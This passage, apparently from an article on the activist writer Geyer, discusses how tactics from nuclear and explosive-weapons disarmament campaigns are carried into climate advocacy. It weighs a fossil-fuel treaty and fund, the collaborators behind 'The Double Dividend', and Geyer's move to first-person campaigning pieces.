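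That is a good argument for a ban, because investors can shun a weapons manufacturer whether or not its government has signed a treaty. It is a much weaker argument for a fund, which needs contributions, because states outside the treaty pay nothing. The treaty might still help make new oil fields disreputable, but the proposal to use military budgets to finance the transition depends on the countries with large ones.

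### What carried over from disarmament

RCW took the same approach in its campaigns on nuclear and explosive weapons, in which willing states went ahead without waiting for everyone to agree. Geyer now applies it to climate negotiations, where heavily armed and high-emitting states have too much influence, according to the paper.

Some people from Geyer's earlier work were also involved in this work. Acheson and Varella commented on drafts of *The Double Dividend*, which quotes at length from a 2020 essay on military spending by Acheson and Madeleine Rees, who was also at WILPF. In the April article with Tan, Geyer calls them colleagues and quotes their prediction that arms-producing governments will change only "when the tides have turned against their weapons and warfare". *The Double Dividend* also describes autonomous weapons as a growing use for minerals that the energy transition needs.

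The style of Geyer's writing has changed more than its argument. Unlike the dry 2019 report, the articles with Tan are openly campaigning pieces, written partly in the first person. In the second article, Geyer describes spending years watching the peace and climate movements "talk past each other".
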